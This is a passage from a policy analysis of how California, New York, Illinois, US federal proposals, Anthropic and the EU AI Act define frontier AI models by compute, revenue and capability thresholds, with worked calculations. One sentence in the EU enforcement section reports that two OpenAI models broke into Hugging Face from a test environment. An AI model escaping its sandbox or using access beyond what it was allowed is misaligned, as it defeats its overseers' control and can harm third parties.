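The cost condition reassured start-ups, but it also meant that the amount of computing needed to qualify would rise as computing became cheaper. Clark estimated in March 2024 that 10^26 operations would cost $69 million, not counting failed runs. At that price, a model needed about 1.45 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million. If computing has become cheaper at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, $100 million would buy about 3.6 × 10^26 operations at the end of 2026. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have qualified in 2024, but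 a new model trained with the same number would not qualify now, even though better methods would probably make it more capable.

Under the bill, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. If they used fewer operations, the modified copy counted as a derivative, and the original developer's duty to guard against severe harm extended to it. This would have been hard on companies that publish their weights, because they would have had to plan for changes they could not see or undo.

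### The veto

SB 1047 would have imposed heavy duties on developers of models that met its definition. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that succeeded it, describes these duties. Before training, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the model down completely. It would also have had to hire outside auditors, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties for violations that caused harm could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for repeat offences. For a model that only just met the definition, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

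Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He warned that its focus on expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

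Newsom was right that the bill left out dangerous small models, since no existing protein-design tool came near either of its thresholds. This is a reason for a law to cover such models too, but it doesn't show that large ones should go unregulated. Newsom did not suggest a definition that would cover both.

His complaint about context would have led to a law about how organisations use AI in areas such as lending or medicine. Such a law would do little to prevent the harms SB 1047 was written to address, since someone seeking help with a weapon could get it from a general chatbot that no hospital or bank used.

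### SB 53 and the September 2025 changes

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, excludes small specialised models more firmly than the earlier bill did. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and dropped the cost condition, but it covers only foundation models, a restriction SB 1047 did not have. If someone had spent enough on a large genome model, SB 1047 might have covered it, but under SB 53 its developer could argue that it is not a foundation model.

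The new law, SB 53, was acceptable mostly because its duties are lighter. It doesn't forbid the release of any model, but it requires companies to publish what they do about catastrophic risk, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The governor's warning about a false sense of security is a weaker objection to a disclosure law, though readers of the published reports could still forget how many models the reports leave out.

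The bill became narrower again in its last weeks. The Assembly committee lists the changes that its author, Senator Wiener, had accepted "to address opposition concerns":

- The revenue line for a "large" developer rose from $100 million to $500 million a year.
- Foundation models below the compute line dropped out.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- A requirement for independent audits from 2030 disappeared.
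- The Attorney General lost the power to adjust which developers the law covers, and a state department gained the task of advising the legislature instead.

The second change matters most for the definition because it removed the smaller models of companies whose largest models are covered. The law only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their other foundation models.

### How California counts and whom it covers

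SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. The total includes the computing power used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

That rule is clear when one company does all the training. But one company might train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publish its weights, and a second might download it and apply another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes the result a frontier model. But the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to exceed the threshold. Neither company has used that much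 itself. Read literally, the statute would leave California with a frontier model but no frontier developer, and nobody would have to report on the model.

The state could argue that when the second company builds on the model, the first company's training operations count toward the second company's total. That reading would close the gap, but it would put the duties on a firm that did less than a fifth of the training. SB 1047's rule for fine-tuned models would not have settled this case either, because it applied only when the original model was already above the threshold.

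The words "intends to use" are more useful because they cover a developer that has started a large training run but not finished it, so duties such as whistleblower protection apply while the model is still in training.

A frontier developer of any size must report critical safety incidents, and it must publish a short transparency report when it releases a frontier model. The transparency report includes, for example, the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Only a "large frontier developer", whose annual revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summaries of its risk assessments. The revenue figure includes affiliates' revenue and income unrelated to AI.

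A start-up with $400 million in revenue could therefore release a model trained with 10^27 operations and tell the public which languages the model supports without saying whether it had tested whether the model could help with weapons. The start-up would still have to report any incident after the release, and it could not lie about the risks.

### Distillation and New York's first definition

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had settled on the final wording of its own law. According to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, the original Act covered any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, as well as any model distilled from one.

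In distillation, a developer trains a small model, called the student, to reproduce the answers that a large model, called the teacher, gives to a very large number of questions. A developer who has the teacher's weights can also use the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next word, which carry more information than the one word it chose. Written-out reasoning is especially useful because the student can learn a method along with the result. The student is usually weaker than its teacher but much stronger than a model of the same size trained only on ordinary text.

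Suppose that a teacher with 10^12 parameters, trained with just over 10^26 operations, writes 10^12 tokens of answers for a student with 3 × 10^10 parameters:

- Writing the answers: 2 × 10^12 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24 operations
- Training the student on them: 6 × 3 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^23 operations
- The student's earlier training on ordinary text: about 3 × 10^24 operations

The student's total is about 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the threshold, even if a regulator counts those the teacher used to write the answers. California's rule adds up the operations spent on the same model, and the student is a new model with its own weights, so the 10^26 operations that produced the teacher don't carry over. A company that instead shrank the teacher by deleting its least useful weights and retraining the rest would be modifying the teacher, and would probably have to count the operations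 used to train the teacher as well, even if the resulting model had the same abilities as the student.

New York's distillation clause would have treated both as frontier models. In the bill the legislature passed, a distilled model qualified only if its own compute cost more than $5 million, while Cooley describes that figure as part of the test for deciding which developers the law covered.

The clause covered fewer developers than it seems to, because the duties fell only on a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company below that threshold that distilled a rival's model for $6 million would have had a frontier model but no duties under the Act. In practice, the clause applied to smaller models from companies that the Act already covered.

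### What New York gave up in March 2026

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on the condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. Wiley lists the compute threshold among the amendment's additions, but according to Cooley, the original Act already had one.

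The amendment replaced New York's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer with California's, almost word for word. This removed the cost condition and the distillation clause. New York also dropped its annual audit requirement and its ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Some of these changes broadened the law. Without the cost condition, the computing threshold in New York's definition no longer rises as computing gets cheaper, so the amended definition will cover some large models that the original would have missed. The amendment also lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries in the definition of catastrophe from 100 or more people to more than 50. But removing the distillation clause left a gap that the other changes don't fill.

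A large company can now train a teacher model above the threshold, keep it for internal use, and sell only the student model. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a frontier model, but the student isn't one, so the company would not have to publish a report for it. The company would still have to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using the teacher internally. If it had tested the teacher thoroughly, the results would be a fair guide to the student's abilities, because a student rarely exceeds its teacher in knowledge of a dangerous subject.

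They would be a poor guide to the student model's safeguards. A student may refuse to answer questions about viruses less reliably than its teacher does. The problem is worse if the company publishes the student's weights, since users can then remove the refusals. Neither state requires anyone to check the student's safeguards.

New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited universities there when they do academic research. It also forbids large frontier developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until they have filed a disclosure statement. The regulator must publish a list of the developers who file, who thereby accept that they meet the definition. California's statute does not require such a list.

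### Illinois

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes quickly.

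SB 315 also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). California and New York each removed an audit requirement to get their laws passed. Audits make it more expensive for a company to fall under the definition, so a company near the boundary has more reason to care how Illinois counts its compute and revenue than how California does.

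CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The definitions followed the same pattern. Clauses that extended them beyond the largest training runs, based on performance, distillation or the inclusion of smaller foundation models, were all removed before the California and New York laws were finalized.

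### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It copies California's definition of a foundation model, its 10^26 threshold and most of its counting rule. It also partly resolves an ambiguity in California's law by dropping the words about what the developer itself "has used" and requiring only that the model's training meet the specification.

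The bill's main addition is a different way to measure developers. It looks at the preceding 36 months, and a company must pass a revenue test and a spending test together:

| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None required | None required | Transparency and incident reports |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework and annual audit |
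| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

Spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company records it. The revenue threshold for the large tier works out at less than $17 million a year, a thirtieth of California's. This brings in well-funded start-ups that spend heavily long before they sell much. But a company must meet both the spending and revenue tests, so a laboratory that spends $2 billion a year and sells nothing stays in the lowest tier.

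The federal bill also changes which harms count. California's law counts a model's help with a weapon only if it is "expert-level", while the federal test is whether the help is publicly available. The federal bill also adds cyber weapons to the weapons covered. It treats any unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident, whereas in California theft of the weights qualifies only if it leads to death or injury.

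The bill's strongest power would apply to frontier developers of any size, from a start-up with one large model to Google. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier developer's work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The power would not cover models below 10^26 operations, however dangerous, because they are not frontier models. The Commerce Department could raise this threshold by regulation but not lower it.

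The July text would also have stopped states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for frontier transparency, audits or incident reporting. The summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The federal definition would have become much more important, because a state that thought the 10^26 threshold too high could no longer have set a lower one.

Trahan later revised the bill. The newsletter Transformer, in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026), compared the revision with two other proposals and reported that none of the three would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

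A mistake in the definition would do more harm under these proposals than under SB 53. If SB 53 wrongly covers a harmless model, its developer has to do some paperwork, but a licensing law could delay the product for months. The SAFE AI draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The government could use a count of training operations to identify which companies such a limit applied to, but it would need a measure of ability to know whether they were complying.

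### Anthropic's lower line

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a training-compute threshold one-tenth of the one in the state laws. Its Advanced AI Framework would cover developers that both develop models trained with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Nine months earlier, the company had supported SB 53, which set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

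Anthropic says it based the scope on its current understanding of what it takes to train potentially dangerous models. It expects that the compute needed may fall further, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense over time. It also says some parts of the framework are more certain than others, but gives no evidence for 10^25 in particular.

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The next day, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked its compute threshold. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but predicted that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

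Sacks has a point about the compute threshold alone. Dozens of models had passed 10^25 operations by mid-2025, and training one gets cheaper every year. At the prices used above, such a run would now cost about $3 million. But the draft may keep the June framework's financial condition, since Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, described the draft as "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" (quoted in full in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If so, the bill would apply to a start-up only once it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on research. Few companies in Silicon Valley do either. Sacks's objection would then hold only for start-ups that grow very large, though he did say "eventually", which allows for such growth.

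Safety advocates criticised the draft for almost the opposite reason. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act because evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court before blocking a model. The draft would also override the three state laws. It could therefore leave the government with less power over the models it covers, even though it lowers the compute threshold.

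Part of the problem with Anthropic's draft bill was that it reused the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and reached the casualty or damage figures in that definition. California wrote those figures to tell companies which risks to assess and describe. They are much harder to meet as a condition for blocking a model, because someone has to predict the size of a disaster before it happens. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures for its emergency orders, but would let the Secretary act on a preliminary finding and defend it afterwards. Cimino said it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

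### Whether the developer's size should matter

All the current texts base at least some of a developer's duties on its finances. The usual argument is that safety work costs money and large companies can pay for it. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it added that start-ups and smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models.

A more ambitious proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would give less weight to rules about particular models and uses, and apply frontier regulation to companies based on criteria such as their yearly spending on AI research or compute. The rules would often cover a company's procedures and activities. This suits risks that do not come from a single finished model, such as weak security or the careless use of unreleased models inside a laboratory.

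A company-based test also partly solves the distillation problem, because the law can cover every model the company offers. Under Anthropic's framework, six-monthly risk reports would cover all the models a developer serves to outside users, so a student model far below the compute threshold would appear in the same report as its teacher. SB 53 uses revenue only to add duties for developers whose models have already passed 10^26 operations, so it gets the savings of a company test without this benefit.

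The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet told California legislators that SB 53 should "focus on model risk, not developer size". They pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a highly influential model, and quoted a warning from the governor's expert group that thresholds based on a developer's properties might overlook key players. The expert group had also worried that such thresholds could catch huge companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

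The letter overstated its case by describing SB 53 as applying only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. The Assembly committee's analysis shows that smaller frontier developers also have duties. DeepSeek is a better example of the problem with the compute threshold. Training its V3 model took about a thirtieth of 10^26 operations, so the model would fall outside SB 53 whatever DeepSeek's revenue. The concern about large companies experimenting with AI does not apply to SB 53 either, because a company such as a supermarket chain has no duties unless it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations.

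The groups were right that revenue is a poor indicator of danger. The table shows how the texts apply to five hypothetical developers whose finances have stayed the same for three years.

| Developer | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $100 million revenue, $1.5 billion AI spending a year | Lower tier | Large | Covered |
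| Research laboratory: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, no revenue, $2 billion AI spending a year | Lower tier | Lower tier | Covered |
| Industrial group: 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, $40 billion revenue, none from AI, $200 million AI spending a year | Large | Lower tier | Not covered |
| App company: 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $600 million AI revenue, $800 million AI spending a year | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Small firm with a distilled model: 5 × 10^24 FLOP, $5 million revenue | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

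California's revenue test can put an industrial group that has trained one model under heavier duties than a laboratory that spends ten times as much on AI. Spending is the better measure because it reflects what a company is attempting, whether or not it has customers yet. The FRONTIER Act weakens that advantage by requiring revenue as well. Anthropic's version avoids the problem by accepting either AI revenue or spending on AI research and development.

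None of the company-size tests covers the small firm in the last row, and one that did would also cover thousands of other firms. The Institute for Law & AI advised the California expert group to combine compute thresholds with tiers, exemptions and more than one definition, and considered capability evaluations a particularly promising complement. Those evaluations could identify a distilled model that had kept its teacher model's dangerous abilities, if someone were required to run them on it.

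## The EU's fixed presumption and movable standard

The threshold Anthropic proposed to Congress, 10^25 operations, has been in European law since the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" rather than "frontier models", and combines a relative definition with an absolute one.

Article 3(64) sets a relative standard, defining "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This is close to the wording that countries agreed at Bletchley. The absolute threshold is in *Article 51*, whose official text the European Commission publishes online. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A model with such capabilities counts as having systemic risk. The Commission, the EU's executive body, can also give a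 model that status by its own decision.

The Act defines systemic risk much more broadly than California defines catastrophic risk, and sets no minimum number of deaths. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, able to spread at scale, and significant for the EU market because of the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists examples from the Act's preamble: easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale.

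### Which models count as general-purpose

These rules apply only to general-purpose models. Article 3(63) requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, but it contains no test that a developer could run. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate either language, including computer code and speech, or images or video from text.

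The number comes from a remark in the Act's preamble that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission estimated that training eight models of roughly that size took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations. One had 1.54 billion parameters and learned from 18 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula comes to about 1.7 × 10^23. The consultation draft had suggested 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its smaller examples, which academic groups and nonprofits had trained only for research, were unrepresentative.

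The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, and an unusually versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations can be. A chess program or a weather model does not meet the criterion at any size because it cannot produce language or pictures from text. The same reasoning would probably exclude xTrimoPGLM-100B, the protein model whose training compute was six times the American biology threshold.

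### One model through the procedure

Suppose a European start-up plans a dense model with 200 billion parameters. It will also use an older model, with 500 billion parameters, to write some of the training text. It expects to need:

- Pre-training on 7 × 10^12 tokens: 6 × 2 × 10^11 × 7 × 10^12 = 8.4 × 10^24 operations
- Reinforcement learning: 1.2 × 10^24 operations
- Writing 1.5 × 10^12 tokens of training text: 2 × 5 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^12 = 1.5 × 10^24 operations

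The total is about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. The start-up intends to keep only the best fifth of the text that the older model generates, but the guidelines require developers to count the operations used to generate discarded text too, unless that text is publicly accessible. If the start-up could count only the fifth it keeps, the total would be 9.9 × 10^24, just under the threshold.

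Developers must generally count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. They can leave out safety testing, experiments that only gave the engineers information, and the training of auxiliary models that score answers. They can also leave out the training of a parent model used in distillation, so the operations that produced the start-up's older model do not count. The student model from the discussion of New York's law, at about 5 × 10^24 operations, would reach only half the EU threshold.

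The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. A developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore use 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within that margin.

The start-up must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate a model's training compute before pre-training begins. The notification gives the estimate to two significant digits and explains the method.

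When it notifies the Commission, the start-up can argue that its model is an exception. Its best argument is probably that the model will not match the most advanced ones. It can offer benchmark results or, if the model does not exist yet, forecasts based on smaller models. The Commission will consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold, and an excess of only 11% helps the start-up. But the start-up bears the burden of proof, and forecasts are weak evidence about dangerous skills.

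The start-up could instead concede that its model is among the best and argue that it still poses no systemic risk. The guidelines rule out arguing that safeguards will prevent harm. The Commission treats safeguards as a way of meeting the duties, so a provider whose model refuses dangerous requests still has to meet those duties.

The extra duties still apply while the Commission considers the start-up's arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day the start-up learns of the decision, but it must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission plans to reject the arguments, the start-up can first see a draft of the decision and respond.

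A model can also enter the category without passing 10^25. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. According to Prighter's *Annex XIII*, these include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the compute, and the kinds of input and output. The Commission also considers capability tests, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it. The annex sets a second fixed threshold, based on reach instead of ability, by presuming that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

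If the start-up's next model took 6 × 10^24 operations but thousands of companies adopted it, the Commission could designate it. The start-up could ask for a reassessment only after six months, and would need new reasons.

### What the status requires

Developers of all general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation rules, but they lose the exemption if they pose systemic risk. A developer of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

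Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code names four systemic risks that its signatories must always assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- Loss of control
- Cyberattacks
- Harmful manipulation of people

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but their own findings largely determine which of these they assess in depth. Discrimination at scale, which the Act's preamble gives as an example of systemic risk, is not among the four. The code's list is therefore narrower than the Act's and closer to the Bletchley agenda, with manipulation as the main addition.

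### Fine-tuning someone else's model

The Act allows for modified models but does not say when the person who modifies one takes on a developer's duties. Under the guidelines, this happens when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicator of such a change is that the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

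If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the relevant threshold instead. The table applies the rule to two open-weight models and two whose compute is unknown, assuming the Commission has not designated DeepSeek-V3.

| Original model | Original training (FLOP) | Modifier becomes the provider above | Resulting status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | General-purpose |
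| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | Systemic risk |
| Unknown, with systemic risk | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | Systemic risk |
| Unknown, other general-purpose | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | General-purpose |

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than these figures. Training Llama 3.1 405B on another 100 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, roughly a fifty-thousandth of what the rule requires. A modifier would have to train it on more than five trillion tokens to become the provider. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify, and its *General FAQ* describes the circumstances as exceptional. Companies that apply very heavy reinforcement learning to an open-weight model are the most likely to reach the threshold.

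If the original was an ordinary general-purpose model, a modifier that passes the threshold has duties only for the modification. It has to document its changes and summarise the training data it used. If the original had systemic risk, the law presumes that the new model does too, and the modifier has to notify the Commission and meet the full set of safety duties.

The rule protects small firms, but compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. Removing a model's refusals, or restoring knowledge of viruses that its developer had filtered out, can take very little training. The Commission could still treat such a change as significant, because the one-third threshold is only an indicator, but someone making it on a few rented chips would not expect to be regulated as a developer.

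The original developer remains responsible in such cases. The guidelines justify the one-third line by saying that a developer cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. This creates the same difficulty for a company that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk as California's SB 1047 would have.

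The European rules also have a gap like the one in California's counting rule. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and publishes it, and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the presumption's threshold, but the addition is less than a third of the original, so under the indicative test the second company is not the provider. The first company's own training stayed below the threshold. The Commission could designate the modified model, but it would first have to decide who was responsible for it.

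A company can become a model's provider without modifying the model. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the European market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU takes on the provider's obligations. European companies that use foreign open-weight models therefore have to check the licence for such an exclusion, as well as count the compute they use in their own training.

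### How the rules stood in late 2026

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand information and access to models, require risk reduction, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with developers and use its formal powers where those are not enough.

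The EU's AI Office, which supervises the developers, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. The office must therefore have at least a working idea of which developers belong in that category. Its unit that evaluates models had only 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

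Safety incidents soon tested the new powers. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the breach from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", quoted by Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The compute threshold made little difference here, since both companies clearly develop some of the most advanced models.

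The threshold has not changed. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would exceed the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to a change.

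In June the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the 10^25 presumption or the procedure for contesting it. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the package mostly gave the EU more time.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. By early December 2026, there was no confirmed sign that the Commission had published the list or designated a model under Annex XIII, or that any developer had successfully contested the presumption. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, but under the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act.

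### Whether the combination works

Combining a fixed presumption with a movable standard could address several weaknesses of the other definitions. A developer can tell before training whether the presumption will apply, which no purely relative definition allows. If progress makes 10^25 an ordinary amount of compute, developers of weaker models can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a strong model that took little compute to train.

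The procedure also handles ageing models better than a strict reading of the Seoul commitments. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and the developer presents its objections with that notification. Article 52 provides for later reassessment only if the Commission designated the model under Annex XIII. A model classified because it crossed the compute threshold therefore has no evident way to lose that classification when a rival overtakes it, and its developer has to keep managing its risks while people use it.

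In practice, the fixed compute threshold largely determines which developers must notify the Commission. The qualitative standard covers any general-purpose model that matches the most advanced ones, including a distilled model far below the 10^25 threshold. But under the guidelines, until the Commission adopts further benchmarks by regulation, a developer must notify only if it passes the threshold or heavily modifies a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A developer that does neither need not compare its model with anyone else's. The Act's preamble says that benchmarks should supplement the threshold, but LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission gave low priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria in 2026, while keeping a review of the threshold on its list.

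Among developers whose models exceed the threshold, the burden falls mostly on mid-tier companies. OpenAI gains nothing from contesting the presumption, but a company whose model took 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train and trails the leaders might gain a lot. To contest it, the company has to prepare evidence, meet the safety duties while it waits for a decision, and accept that the Commission could later designate the model anyway. Many such companies may find it cheaper to comply. Dozens of models had passed the threshold by mid-2025, although the category is meant for the most advanced ones.

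So far the EU's approach has the predictability of a fixed line and most of its errors, along with some of the uncertainty of a relative standard. The Commission could correct many of those errors without new legislation by using its designation and rebuttal powers and publishing the results. Even a few published rebuttal decisions would help the start-up in the example, which cannot tell how far behind the leaders a model must be before the Commission stops counting it among the most advanced.

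## Definitions by tested capability

The European Commission uses training compute to identify the most capable models because it has not yet settled on a test of their capabilities. Under their own safety rules, the largest AI developers test models directly for particular dangerous skills, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and add safeguards when a model reaches a set level. In June 2026 the US government adopted the same approach for hacking skills, but it keeps the level secret.

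A *capability threshold* of this kind is an absolute definition, and it applies however little compute the model's training took.

### Which models the companies test

Companies promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit, and state laws now require large developers to publish one. In its framework, a company decides which models to test, which abilities count as dangerous, and what it will do about a model that has them. When a framework's title includes the word "frontier", the word usually refers only to the models the company tests.

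Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, most clearly separates testing for frontier capabilities from testing for dangerous ones. Microsoft first runs general benchmarks on its most advanced models, in skills such as reasoning, planning and software engineering, to see whether they have frontier capabilities. It then assesses more deeply whether the models that do well could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or do advanced AI research on their own. The benchmarks are a relative test, because a high score is one near those of the best models, while the deeper assessment is closer to absolute, because it concerns what somebody could do with the model.

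Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) and Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) both focus on the company's most advanced models and then judge them against defined levels of danger. This saves effort because a weak model is unlikely to have rare skills, but it can miss dangerous models. A model fine-tuned on virology data might reason no better than the previous year's chatbots and still reach a weapons threshold, and its scores on general tests would give nobody a reason to check.

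OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies more broadly. It covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger level that existing safeguards don't address. That includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, powerful agents that only its staff use, and distilled models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. OpenAI therefore has to estimate how dangerous a system might be before deciding whether to test it.

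In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with California's law and the EU's code of practice. The document states that the company's older framework "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds". A model below both legal compute thresholds could therefore still have to go through OpenAI's own tests.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, has the broadest scope. Under the April version's scope rules, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering every publicly released model it still offers. The report also covers an unreleased model if it could pose significant risks beyond those in an earlier report, and always if Anthropic uses it for large-scale, fully autonomous research. For a public model, comparison with other models affects only the timing. If a new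 release is significantly more capable than the models in the last report, Anthropic must publish a discussion of the difference without waiting for the next report. All these comparisons are with Anthropic's own models, so it does not have to estimate what its rivals' models can do.

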